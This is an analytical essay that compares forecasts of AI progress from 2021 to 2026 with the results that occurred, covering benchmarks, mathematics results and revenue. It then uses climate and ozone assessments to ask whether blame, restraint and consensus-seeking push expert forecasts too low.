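The institute explains that many of the questions concerned unlikely events, which didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. Simple methods do well on such questions. The comparison suggests that months of discussion and incentives added little to what forecasters could have achieved by extending past trends. It doesn't show that this method would have predicted the AI scores, which were a small part of the total.

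### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

Before the XPT, AI researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky had also estimated the chance that an AI would win Olympiad gold. They had long disagreed about how suddenly AI would advance, and in November 2021 they looked for a question on which they would make different predictions. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano gave an 8% chance that, in at least one year from 2022 to 2025, an AI built before the contest would win gold under the usual time limits, while Yudkowsky gave at least 16%.

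AI won gold in the last of those four years, so both had thought the outcome unlikely and Yudkowsky had been less wrong. Christiano had worked out beforehand how much this should count. A result that one person thought twice as likely as another did should double that person's credibility relative to the other's:

16% ÷ 8% = 2

If no AI had won, Christiano would have gained much less, since he had given that outcome a 92% chance and Yudkowsky 84%, a ratio of only 1.1. He doubted that even the doubling should be taken at face value, because neither of them had thought very carefully about the question. He also said a gold medal would be evidence that his ranges were generally too narrow.

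Christiano was more doubtful that an AI would solve the hardest problem of a contest in those years, and gave that a 4% chance. His doubt proved justified in 2025, when the systems that won gold all failed on problem 6, which is usually the hardest. Planned Obsolescence reports that several AI systems got full marks in July 2026, a year after his deadline.

One commenter on Christiano's post foresaw how an AI could win gold without solving the hardest problem. The commenter, a former Olympiad medallist who had helped judge a similar contest, thought software could probably already solve most of the geometry problems. An AI that could also solve the easiest combinatorics problem would then need only one more, in algebra or number theory, to win gold. On this view, gold was much more likely than a solution to the hardest problem, whereas Christiano had estimated that it was only twice as likely.

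Others also gave higher odds than Christiano and the XPT participants. When a reader opened a small prediction market on the question, an early trader found the price at 58% and bet it down to 40%. A later post, *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, records a wager that proved correct. But a few public bets are weak evidence of what most people believed, because those who expected an AI to win had more reason to advertise it than those with no opinion.

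### What AI researchers expected in 2023

Benchmarks cover only tasks that can be marked automatically. To get a broader view, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. In autumn 2023, after the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, they asked these researchers when each of 39 tasks would become feasible for AI. A task counted as feasible once one of the best-funded laboratories could get an AI to do it within a year if it chose to.

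About 250 people made forecasts for each task, each giving three pairs of years and probabilities. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. For most tasks, the average curve showed at least an even chance that AI would succeed within ten years. The exceptions included mathematics, where the researchers expected it to take 22 years for AI to have an even chance of proving theorems worthy of today's top journals, and 27 years for solving famous open problems, such as those with a million-dollar Millennium Prize.

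AI systems did both about three years after the survey. The error is slightly larger than that timing suggests because, by definition, a task becomes feasible up to a year before anyone demonstrates it.

The exact number of years deserves little weight, because the wording of the question strongly affected the answers. Half the respondents were given years and asked for probabilities, while the other half were given probabilities and asked for years. The first group gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task within 34 years, and the second group gave them an even chance within 17. But even if halved, the mathematics forecasts would still have been several times too long.

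In a similar survey in mid-2022, the researchers had expected AI to need years before it could write a high-school history essay or answer simple factual questions better than an expert using a search engine. According to Planned Obsolescence, ChatGPT and GPT-4 achieved both within months. The researchers then revised their forecasts only modestly. Of the 32 tasks in both surveys, they moved 21 to earlier dates and 11 to later ones, and the average date came forward by one year.

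These examples can't show how often the researchers were wrong in each direction. A forecast that AI would first do a task in 2045 can only have resolved by 2026 if AI did the task early, so all the resolved forecasts of this kind are underpredictions. A fair count would also include tasks that the researchers expected by 2026 and that AI still can't do.

In an older survey, from 2016, Katja Grace asked AI researchers about many of the same tasks. Planned Obsolescence considers those forecasts reasonably well calibrated. Enough time has passed for errors in both directions to appear, with language and programming advancing faster than the researchers expected and games and robotics advancing more slowly.

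### How many independent misses?

This record contains more than a dozen low forecasts, but many of them repeat the same error. When Minerva scored 50.3% on MATH in June 2022, it exceeded the medians that Hypermind's forecasters had given for 2022, 2023 (21%) and 2024 (31%). Hypermind's forecasters and the XPT's superforecasters also underestimated much the same technology when their MMLU forecasts were too low.

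The two large misses of 2022 are more plausibly separate. DeepMind's Chinchilla set the MMLU record, and Minerva, from its sister company Google, set the MATH record three months later. But both were large language models that benefited from the same recent advances. In 2023, GPT-4 set the MMLU record, and a version of it that OpenAI had trained further set the MATH record.

The underpredictions can reasonably be grouped into about three surprises: the advances of early 2022, GPT-4 in 2023, and the progress that led to MATH scores above 94% and Olympiad gold by 2025. Even if the three were independent, unbiased forecasters would miss low on all of them one time in eight. This record suggests a conservative bias but is far from proving one. GPT-4 also surprised Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd much less than it surprised Hypermind's forecasters.

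The XPT probabilities allow a slightly sharper test, because they show how large the misses were as well as their direction. The superforecasters' four probabilities multiply to about 0.003%, but multiplying four probabilities gives a small number even when the forecasts are good. If the four outcomes were independent, a calibrated forecaster would get a product this small or smaller about 0.8% of the time. For the experts, the same calculation gives 13%.

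However, the four outcomes were not independent. If a single advance in language models decided all of them, they are worth no more as evidence than one forecast. Using the average probabilities as a rough guide, the superforecasters gave that outcome about a one in ten chance and the experts about one in four. Even on this generous reading, the superforecasters' record gives some evidence of bias, while the experts' gives very little.

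Some forecasts overestimated progress, which also limits what can be concluded from the record. Hypermind's forecasters overestimated progress on adversarial CIFAR-10, and the XPT participants overestimated two climate technologies by wide margins. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, cites a 2021 analysis of 64 resolved Metaculus questions about AI, which found a weak and inconclusive tendency to expect faster progress than occurred. Those questions resolved before the surprises of 2022, so the analysis is consistent with the later underestimates, but it makes it unlikely that forecasters had always underestimated AI.

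From 2021 to 2023, most forecasters underestimated how fast language models would improve at mathematics and at answering exam questions, and some gave the results that occurred almost no chance. It is harder to tell from three years of data whether forecasters habitually underpredict AI progress, and those asked from late 2024 came within a point of the best FrontierMath score for 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

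## Did forecasters correct the error from late 2024 onwards?

By 2025, people who followed AI closely had largely stopped underpredicting benchmark scores a year ahead. A broader panel of experts still forecast too little progress, and almost everyone badly misjudged how soon AI would solve famous open problems in mathematics. Forecasters overestimated some of AI's effects on business, work and public opinion and underestimated others.

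### The AI Digest survey for 2025

The close FrontierMath forecast came from a survey that AI Digest, a website and newsletter about AI, opened in late 2024. 421 people forecast where AI would be at the end of 2025. Most had found the survey through the newsletter or on X. According to Epoch AI, which helped analyse the answers, 73% said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, mostly five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

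| Benchmark | Task | Record at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine-learning research | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real problems in Python software | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Professional hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a desktop computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics with checkable answers | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |

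On RE-Bench, the starting code scores 0 and human experts score 1. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which sharply raised two of the records.

Four of the five results were above the median forecast, two of them only slightly. If each result had been equally likely to be above or below the forecast, at least four would have been above it about 19% of the time, so there is little sign of a directional bias. The errors were also much smaller than before. On the four benchmarks with percentage scores, the results were on average 6.6 points above the forecasts, whereas Hypermind's forecasters had missed the 2022 MATH score by nearly 38 points.

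Respondents could also give a range that they were 80% sure would contain the result. An average of 81% of these ranges did so across the five benchmarks, from 70% for Cybench to 87% for SWE-bench Verified. That looks like good calibration, but fewer than four in ten respondents gave a valid range, and they were all forecasting the same five outcomes.

The accuracy of the FrontierMath forecast was also partly luck. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual score among people who answered before o3, and about 10% above it among those who answered afterwards. The starting figure of 24% came from OpenAI's test of o3. In Epoch AI's tests, which also determined the final result, o3's best score was about 18.7%. Respondents therefore expected a gain of 16 points, but the gain measured by Epoch AI's tests alone was 22.

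The RE-Bench forecast may also have been too low. The final score came from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thinks newer models from Anthropic or OpenAI could have done better.

Epoch AI read the few dozen explanations that respondents had written for their Cybench forecasts. Many of these respondents had expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test because they would invite scrutiny. Respondents forecast too high a score on SWE-bench Verified for the opposite reason, since they knew that companies worked hard to improve on that benchmark and advertised the results. Their median forecast of 88% was slightly above the 87% of problems that at least one model had ever solved in Epoch AI's runs.

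The same people were less accurate outside the benchmarks. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion instead of about $6.4 billion. But even from the correct figure, the two- or threefold annual growth that many assumed would have given at most $19.2 billion. Only 58% of their 80% confidence ranges contained the answer.

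Forecasters made the opposite error about public concern, overestimating it. The median respondent predicted that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. The actual figure was about 0.6%, up from roughly 0.4% a year before.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise the official risk levels of its models. Respondents gave a 60% chance of an increase for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. If the three decisions were independent, the chance of all three increases under these forecasts was about 12%, so the result is only mild evidence of underprediction.

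These results don't show that forecasters had learned from 2022, because AI Digest had mostly surveyed a different kind of person. Epoch AI suspects the respondents were more bullish about near-term progress than almost anyone else. Only forecasts from people with more ordinary expectations can show whether the correction had spread.

### What the LEAP panel expected

In June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute began LEAP, a monthly survey of 339 experts from computer science, economics, the AI industry and policy. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*).

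In one of the first surveys, the median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Only 23% of the experts thought it would reach 90% by then. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, puts the record at 94% by September 2026, so AI passed the experts' median forecast for 2030 more than four years early.

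The long horizon doesn't fully explain this miss, because forecasts on this benchmark also varied greatly with who was answering. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel in August 2025, was more bullish than most of the panel but forecast only 32% for the end of 2026. The record was already about 40% at the end of 2025, a figure AI Digest's respondents had predicted months earlier with less evidence.

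That could reflect general optimism more than insight, since AI Digest's respondents also overestimated SWE-bench Verified scores and public concern. Respondents who expected machines to surpass human workers by 2030 forecast the benchmarks no better than the others did.

The panel underpredicted programming too. LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of contest programming problems that its organisers renew regularly. In late 2025, the median expert expected the record on the benchmark's hard problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed on 20 December.

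A comment under the institute's post makes that jump look smaller. The test had only 15 hard problems. When the panel answered, each of the four best models had solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, which added two to the number solved by any model. Luck also matters with so few problems. A model with a true success rate of 20% would solve at least five about one time in six. The record is also the highest of many models' scores, so it tends to belong to a model that was lucky. However, Todd gives a higher record of 53% by the end of 2025, which would be hard to attribute to luck.

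LEAP also asked about the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR times human experts on software tasks, then estimates the task length at which an AI system's success rate falls to a chosen level, here 80%. In a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, when the record was 1.5 hours, the panel forecast what the record would be at the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public.

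On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model. That exceeded the public's median after 18 days and nearly matched the other two medians, with more than seven months to go. In October, Todd thought his own forecast of 6 hours by the end of the year was on track.

The panel forecast AI's importance by 2040 in its first survey and again in spring 2026, using a ten-level scale on which credit cards rank at 7 and electricity at 8. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's hardly changed.

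The Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had expected slower progress on AI benchmarks than the experts had. In spring 2026, however, the superforecasters' median date for an AI system with an 80% time horizon of eight hours was 2028, two years earlier than the experts'.

LEAP asked experts what percentage of its panellists would, in 2030, choose the "rapid" progress scenario as the best match for events. In that scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels and outcompetes any human software engineer. The average expert answered 23%, a much-quoted figure that Murphy and colleagues reported as the chance of rapid progress by 2030. Readers who commented on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's launch post, objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability.

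The two can differ considerably. Suppose someone gives rapid progress a 20% chance, and thinks that 90% of panellists would recognise it if it happened and that 10% would choose it even if it didn't. The expected share of votes is then

0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26%.

The institute corrected its wording, but some respondents may have misread the question, so it is unclear what the 23% measures. Good Judgment, the company that selects superforecasters, made a similar complaint about a later survey in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. It argues that the institute's summary of a question about its own forecasting test gave a very different impression from the full report. Neither criticism affects the benchmark forecasts, because respondents gave those as plain numbers.

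### The mathematics that almost nobody expected

AI researchers' forecasts for mathematics showed no sign of correction. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace repeated the researcher survey in 2024, and more than 1,000 people answered that December. Todd reports that their median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. In 2023, the researchers had expected this to take 27 years, or until 2050. The two dates may come from slightly different calculations, but the forecast had not moved much earlier.

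AI solved one of the Millennium problems 21 months later. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that an OpenAI model settled Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May 2026, the first time a language model had settled a somewhat famous problem. It also reports that OpenAI solved the Millennium problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, in September. Quanta Magazine reports that the proof passed a check in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step of a proof.

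On 6 October, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), 63% were full solutions and another 27% covered special cases. About a fifth were counterexamples, and most of the rest were general proofs.

A proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November. The hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about where a certain function equals zero, has consequences for how the prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with the company's Claude models and published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean. Independent mathematicians ran it through several proof checkers and announced the next day that every step was valid. In mid-2025, the headline result had been the Olympiad gold medal (djbinder, 2026, *Quantifying the mathocalypse*).

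Forecasters had expected the Riemann hypothesis to remain unproven for much longer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, shows that the Metaculus crowd expected a proof in the 2040s as of July, and around 2035 just before the announcement. Mowshowitz warns that many users don't update their forecasts, so the crowd's real expectation was probably somewhat earlier than 2035, though still well after 2026. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050 for a proof with AI's help.

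A median date of 2035 doesn't mean that forecasters had ruled out 2026. If the chance of a proof is the same every year and reaches a total of 50% after nine years, it is

1 − 0.5^(1/9) ≈ 7% a year.

By the same calculation, researchers who expected AI to take until 2054 to solve a famous problem gave about a 4% chance that it would solve one within 21 months. Both forecasts were far off, but on this reading neither ruled out the outcome.

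Other forecasts of the Millennium problems varied widely. LEAP's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040, while a quarter of the experts gave less than 30%. Todd gave 7% by the end of 2027. In late 2025, forecasters on isinlor's (2020) Metaculus question, *Next Millenium Prize Problem solved by AI*, gave a 38% chance that AI would produce the next solution to a Millennium problem, whenever it came.

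Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) had a much later median, December 2035, but only 17 forecasters contributed. The question also required AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the result, so forecasters may have allowed some of that time for publication.

The superforecasters on LEAP still gave only a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved before the end of 2026, which wasn't unreasonable with so little of the year left.

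These misses are closely related. Alpöge's timeline of the Riemann proof begins with one of the results OpenAI announced on 6 October, and the same generation of models produced most of the year's results.

People also tend to ask for forecasts about famous problems, and to remember the ones that AI solved. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 major open problems. OpenAI released full solutions to about 6% of them. Someone who had predicted failure for every problem would have been right far more often than wrong.

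Mowshowitz reports that within about a week of the Riemann proof, traders in a prediction market raised the price for somebody settling P versus NP before 2028 from 5% to more than 50%. P versus NP, another Millennium problem, is the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Mowshowitz thought 5% had been too low but called the jump an overreaction.

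### Todd's scorecard

In October 2026, Todd compared several groups' forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and concluded that almost everyone had underestimated it. By his account, superforecasters and the public were furthest off, experts did better, and AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

Todd's examples go beyond benchmarks. Most panellists expected AI to assist with 4% of work in the United States by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but they had reached $100 billion by July. However, Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on economic growth or employment by now.

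Todd didn't choose these forecasts by a fixed rule. He started with his own March 2025 article, then added questions he had answered for LEAP, the researcher survey, a well-known scenario and statements by company leaders. Several cases overlap, since FrontierMath and the Millennium problems both depend on progress in mathematics. As with the researchers' 2023 survey, he could score long-range forecasts by now only if they had been too low.

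His own formal forecasts for LEAP are a somewhat better sample, because he registered them in advance and reports the accurate ones too. In three of the five he scores, the result fell within his stated range. The other two, on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, were much too low. These forecasts show less underestimation than his headline suggests, though he was more bullish than most forecasters.

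Todd also says Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few to foresee the advances in mathematics. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's prediction "pure fantasy" when he made it in July 2025.

### Forecasts that were too fast

*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI speeds up its own development, is one of the more accurate forecasts on Todd's list. The AI Futures Project, the group behind it, estimates that events have moved 70–90% as fast as the scenario. At that pace, the world would be about two to five months behind the scenario after 18 months. The scenario describes what its authors considered the single most likely course of events, though their median dates were later. It still underestimated revenue. In the scenario, the largest AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

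Todd seems too lenient on company leaders. He suggests that what they expected within six months usually took between six and 18 months. At 18 months, the wait is three times as long as predicted, which is a substantial error.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives a harsher result. Of the five predictions settled by early September 2026, one came true, the Olympiad gold medal. The other four were too optimistic, and three of those came from company leaders. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had predicted that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Sam Altman of OpenAI had predicted that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and Elon Musk of xAI had predicted that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

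This sample is skewed in the opposite direction from Todd's, because the compilers look for the most attention-grabbing predictions. They also count a prediction that comes true a year late as a miss, the same as one that never comes true. And in December 2024 Musk said only that such an AI was "increasingly likely" by the end of 2025 (quoted in *Introducing LEAP*). Still, these short-range forecasts came from people with unusually good access to the technology, and they erred in the opposite direction from the LEAP panel's.

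The fourth missed forecast, older than the others, came from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. He suggested that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would make them obsolete by 2021, but it has not. Like Altman's forecast about the workforce, this one depended on employers reorganising work as well as on what the software could do.

Driverless taxis show how slow that second step can be. They provided 0.27% of ride-hailing trips in the United States in late 2024, according to *Introducing LEAP*, and the median expert expects 20% by the end of 2030. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the forecaster compares AI's capabilities to a battery that charges faster than it discharges. He expects driverless taxis to eventually provide nearly all such trips, but doubts that they will reach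 even 7% by 2027, because their operators must deal with regulations city by city.

The new mathematics has not had much practical effect yet either. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that he knew of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's October results, though he expected mathematicians who understood the ideas to find some.

Revenue doesn't fit this pattern. It depends on customers adopting AI, so a forecaster who expected slow adoption should have been right to predict modest sales. Yet AI Digest's respondents, LEAP's superforecasters and *AI 2027* all predicted too little revenue. Companies can evidently buy a lot of AI before it changes how many people they employ.

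## Do professional norms and incentives explain the underprediction?

Brysse and colleagues attribute low climate assessments to several pressures. Critics punish scientists more for a warning that proves wrong than for a danger they missed, and professional norms of restraint also encourage caution. A group that has to agree on one text then drops the most alarming views that remain. This can explain the low AI forecasts only if the forecasters faced similar pressures.

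### The ozone warning of 1992

Brysse and colleagues take their main example of punishment from ozone research. In January 1992, NASA scientists measured high levels of chlorine monoxide over the Arctic, a sign that severe ozone loss could follow when sunlight returned. In early February, the agency warned in a press release that a hole like the Antarctic one could form that spring. No hole appeared, because the key reactions take place on cloud particles that form only in extreme cold, and the rest of the winter was warmer than expected.

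The Washington Times accused people at NASA of creating a panic for ideological reasons. A Wall Street Journal reporter called the affair "another blow to the credibility of the space agency", and a scientist at another government agency implied that it was "Chicken Little research". A NASA spokesman said the agency would not issue another press release until it had "a complete story to tell".

NASA had said only that an Arctic ozone hole could form. Its critics treated this warning as a failed prediction, although one mild winter didn't refute it. In the unusually cold winter of 2010–11, the Arctic did develop an ozone hole comparable to some over Antarctica. Scientists who expect their warnings to be treated this way have a reason to keep quiet until they are nearly certain.

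The ozone affair concerned a press release, so it doesn't show that such attacks change assessments. Brysse and colleagues rely on interviews for evidence that they do. Neil Harris, an ozone chemist who contributed to two IPCC reports, thought that every report had underemphasised the more extreme possibilities. He partly blamed the treatment of Ben Santer, lead author of the 1995 chapter that attributed global warming to human activity. Industry had "absolutely vilified" Santer, and Harris thought this had made later authors more cautious. His account links attacks on scientists to the content of assessments, but it is one contributor's impression.

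Brysse and colleagues knew of no comparable case in which environmentalists or the political left had attacked scientists for being too undramatic. But by 2013, several prominent climate scientists had publicly criticised the 2007 sea-level range as too low. Scientists therefore faced some penalty for underprediction by then, though probably a milder one than a hostile newspaper campaign.

Outside pressure can also affect vocabulary. Oreskes and Lewandowsky (2015), in *Reticence, Accuracy and Efficacy*, argue that scientists adopted the terms "pause" and "hiatus" for a period of slower warming in trying to respond to contrarians, although the evidence didn't support the idea that warming had stopped. This is a plausible example of critics influencing scientists, but it shows them using misleading terms for past warming rather than making low forecasts.

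### Do one-sided attacks bias a whole field?

A field could become biased even if no individual scientist gave in to fear. *Global warming estimates, media expectations, and the asymmetry of scientific challenge* (Freudenburg and Muselli, 2010) takes this idea from Paul Hirt's research on logging in US public forests. The timber industry hired skilled experts to attack studies that suggested cutting fewer trees, while optimistic studies met much less criticism. Accepted estimates of "sustainable" logging ended up more than twice as high as later research could support.

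Industry attacks alarming findings in climate science, but nobody examines the reassuring ones as harshly. Scientists who try to be fair to both sides will therefore accept too many reassuring results, which should make the consensus too mild.

Freudenburg and Muselli reasoned that if the consensus is too mild, new findings should usually be worse than it suggested. To avoid relying on the IPCC, they sampled articles from the New York Times, Washington Post, Los Angeles Times and Wall Street Journal. An earlier study had found that these newspapers exaggerated scientific doubt about global warming, so they seemed unlikely to favour alarming research. The sample consisted of 137 articles about scientific findings, published in the two coldest and two hottest months of 1998–2002 and 2008.

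| Finding, as reported | Articles | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Worse than previously thought | 117 | 85% |
| About as expected | 15 | 11% |
| Less bad than previously thought | 5 | 4% |

Findings that climate change was worse than expected outnumbered findings that it was better by 23 to 1, with a similar imbalance in both periods. Freudenburg and Muselli called this an initial test and urged caution, but concluded that the IPCC was more likely to understate climate change than to exaggerate it.

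The test has a serious weakness. By their own account, political stories about climate quote think tanks, while science stories usually come from other reporters, who quote scientists. The earlier finding of bias was about climate coverage in general, so it may not apply to the science stories they counted, and science reporters may well prefer bad news. Several articles can also describe the same study.

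The 17 global temperature projections that Hausfather and his colleagues compared with measurements showed no clear tendency to be too high or too low. This is hard to reconcile with the newspaper count, in which new evidence contradicted the consensus in the same direction 23 times out of 24. Most of the articles, 97 of the 137, concerned the implications of climate change, where there was often no numerical projection to check. The newspaper count is decent evidence against the charge that the IPCC exaggerates, but it is weak evidence of how large any underprediction was and no evidence of whether industry attacks caused it.

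### How far would unequal blame lower a forecast?

Suppose a scientist loses *a* units of reputation for every centimetre by which a sea-level forecast proves too high, and *b* units for every centimetre by which it proves too low. Raising the forecast slightly costs *a* per centimetre if the outcome is below it and saves *b* if the outcome is above it. Let F be the scientist's probability that the outcome will be below the forecast. The best forecast is where the expected cost and saving are equal:

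a × F = b × (1 − F)

F = b ÷ (a + b)

So the scientist should report the b/(a + b) quantile of their own beliefs. This is the median if both errors are penalized equally, and the 25th percentile if overprediction is penalized three times as heavily (a = 3b).

Take a scientist whose beliefs follow a bell curve with a mean of 50 cm and a standard deviation of 20 cm. The 25th percentile of a bell curve lies 0.674 standard deviations below its mean:

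50 − 0.674 × 20 ≈ 36.5 cm

The scientist reports 36.5 cm while believing there is a 75% chance that the sea will rise more than that. This can happen without anyone lying, since a scientist who has absorbed the same preference may sincerely regard 36.5 cm as the responsible figure.

The reduction grows with the scientist's uncertainty. With a standard deviation of 5 cm instead of 20 cm, the best report would be 46.6 cm, only 3.4 cm below the mean. This could explain why assessments did better on global temperature than on ice. But researchers also tend to be most uncertain about the processes that their models leave out, so those omissions would produce the same pattern.

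Moderately greater blame for overprediction than for underprediction cannot explain very large errors. If overprediction draws three times as much blame, a scientist's estimate falls by about two-thirds of a standard deviation. A scientist would report the 5th percentile only if overprediction drew 19 times as much blame as underprediction.

The same reasoning applies to a yes-or-no warning such as NASA's. If a false alarm is three times as bad as a missed danger, the scientist should give a warning only when the danger is more than 75% likely. The scientist would then say nothing about an ozone hole with a 50% chance of forming, although most people would probably want to hear about it.

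### Restraint without outside pressure

Brysse and colleagues don't think political attacks fully explain the underprediction. IPCC authors come from many countries, and for most of the period the attacks were concentrated in the United States. Scientists have also often resisted pressure, and some may respond by becoming more outspoken. Brysse and colleagues consider it more important that the pressure works in the same direction as scientists' own restraint, since dramatic results provoke emotions that many scientists feel are out of place in their work.

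To show that these values matter on their own, Brysse and colleagues cite a debate with no industry or policy at stake. In the 1980s and 1990s, many geologists and palaeontologists resisted the idea that a meteorite had wiped out the dinosaurs. The palaeontologist Dale Russell wrote that a colleague would probably prefer a hypothesis that satisfied "the principle of minimum astonishment". Brysse and colleagues trace this attitude to the nineteenth century, when geologists came to associate sudden catastrophes with religious accounts of the Earth's history.

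The debate over dinosaur extinction is good evidence that some scientists disliked catastrophic explanations, but it is less useful for explaining climate projections. Physicists and chemists don't share geology's history, as Brysse and colleagues acknowledge. Being reluctant to accept a new theory about the past is also different from choosing a low estimate of future change.

Statistical practice is a more general example. Researchers usually claim an effect only if chance alone would produce a result that large less than 5% of the time. This rule limits false positives but also causes researchers to miss some real effects. If a real effect is 1.5 times as large as the standard error of its measurement, a study will find a statistically significant result only about 32% of the time, so an assessment that requires significance will usually leave the effect out.

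Requiring statistical significance can make an assessment omit a danger, but it can also make individual papers overstate it. Suppose the true effect is 1.5 standard errors. To pass the usual threshold, the measured effect must be at least 1.96 standard errors, which is 31% larger than the true effect. If journals publish only significant results, readers will rarely see the effect, and the published estimates will always be too large.

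Ross Garnaut, who reviewed climate policy for the Australian government, suggested another social cause, a reluctance to stray far from colleagues' average view. Brysse and colleagues reply that this would cause overestimates as well as underestimates. That is true if the average is about right. If it is out of date and newer evidence points to faster change, staying close to it will make most forecasts too low, even if nobody is trying to avoid dramatic claims.

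### How agreement removes the extremes

In their book *Discerning Experts* (2019), Michael Oppenheimer and colleagues examined how scientists worked together on assessments of acid rain, ozone and the West Antarctic ice sheet. They summarise the book in a Scientific American article, *Scientists Have Been Underestimating the Pace of Climate Change*. Many of the scientists they studied wanted to present a single view. Some feared that officials would mistake disagreement for ignorance and use it as an excuse to do nothing. Others thought that even willing officials would find it hard to act on a mixed message.

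The wish for agreement can lower an estimate even if every author is candid. Oppenheimer and colleagues imagine a group in which most scientists think a quantity lies between 1 and 10, while a few think it could be as high as 100. Everyone accepts that 1 to 10 is possible, so the group reports that range as the consensus and leaves out the possibility of 100.

This works only if the dissenters are mostly on the high side. If others thought the answer could be as low as 0.1, agreement would remove their view as well. Consider five experts who give these ranges for sea-level rise:

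| Expert | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 cm | 60 cm |
| B | 25 cm | 70 cm |
| C | 30 cm | 80 cm |
| D | 35 cm | 90 cm |
| E | 40 cm | 150 cm |

The median low end and the median high end give a range of 30 to 80 cm, while the only values that all five accept are 40 to 60 cm. Insisting on full agreement lowers the midpoint only from 55 to 50 cm, but it cuts the width from 50 to 20 cm. Consensus therefore explains missing worst cases better than it explains low central estimates.

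Oppenheimer and colleagues argue that experts on the West Antarctic ice sheet disagreed about its near future but agreed that it would probably disintegrate in the long run if it didn't do so soon, and that the assessment therefore reported a distant risk. This fits their account, though the authors O'Reilly and her colleagues interviewed had not mentioned pressure to reach a consensus.

The book also reports that scientists expected to lose credibility if they overestimated a threat, but to suffer little or nothing if they underestimated it. These are the unequal penalties in the calculation above, though nobody seems to have measured their ratio. Universities, by contrast, often reward researchers for disagreeing with prominent colleagues, which supports the idea that joint assessments are more cautious than individual work.

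Oppenheimer and colleagues say that these pressures don't explain every underestimate. Their article opens with a revision of old sea-surface temperatures that raised the estimated warming of the oceans by about 0.1 °C. The earlier figure was low because of errors in measurements made with buckets and other crude equipment, and a wish for consensus has no obvious role in those errors.

### Pressures toward alarm

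Critics of climate science usually claim that the incentives encourage exaggeration, since alarming results attract attention and money. They often quote the climate scientist Stephen Schneider, who wrote that scientists "have to offer up scary scenarios". In the full passage, which Brysse and colleagues reproduce, Schneider described a conflict between the need for media coverage and the duty to include every doubt, and he hoped scientists could be both effective and honest. The passage shows that a leading scientist felt pressure to exaggerate, but not that he recommended doing so.

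*No evidence of publication bias in climate change science* (Harlos, Edgell and Hollander, 2016) analysed 1,154 experimental results from 120 articles on how climate change affects marine life. It found no sign that researchers were hiding non-significant results, but they reported larger effects in their abstracts than in the main text. Journals with the highest impact factors, a measure of how often other researchers cite them, also published larger effects, from somewhat smaller samples.

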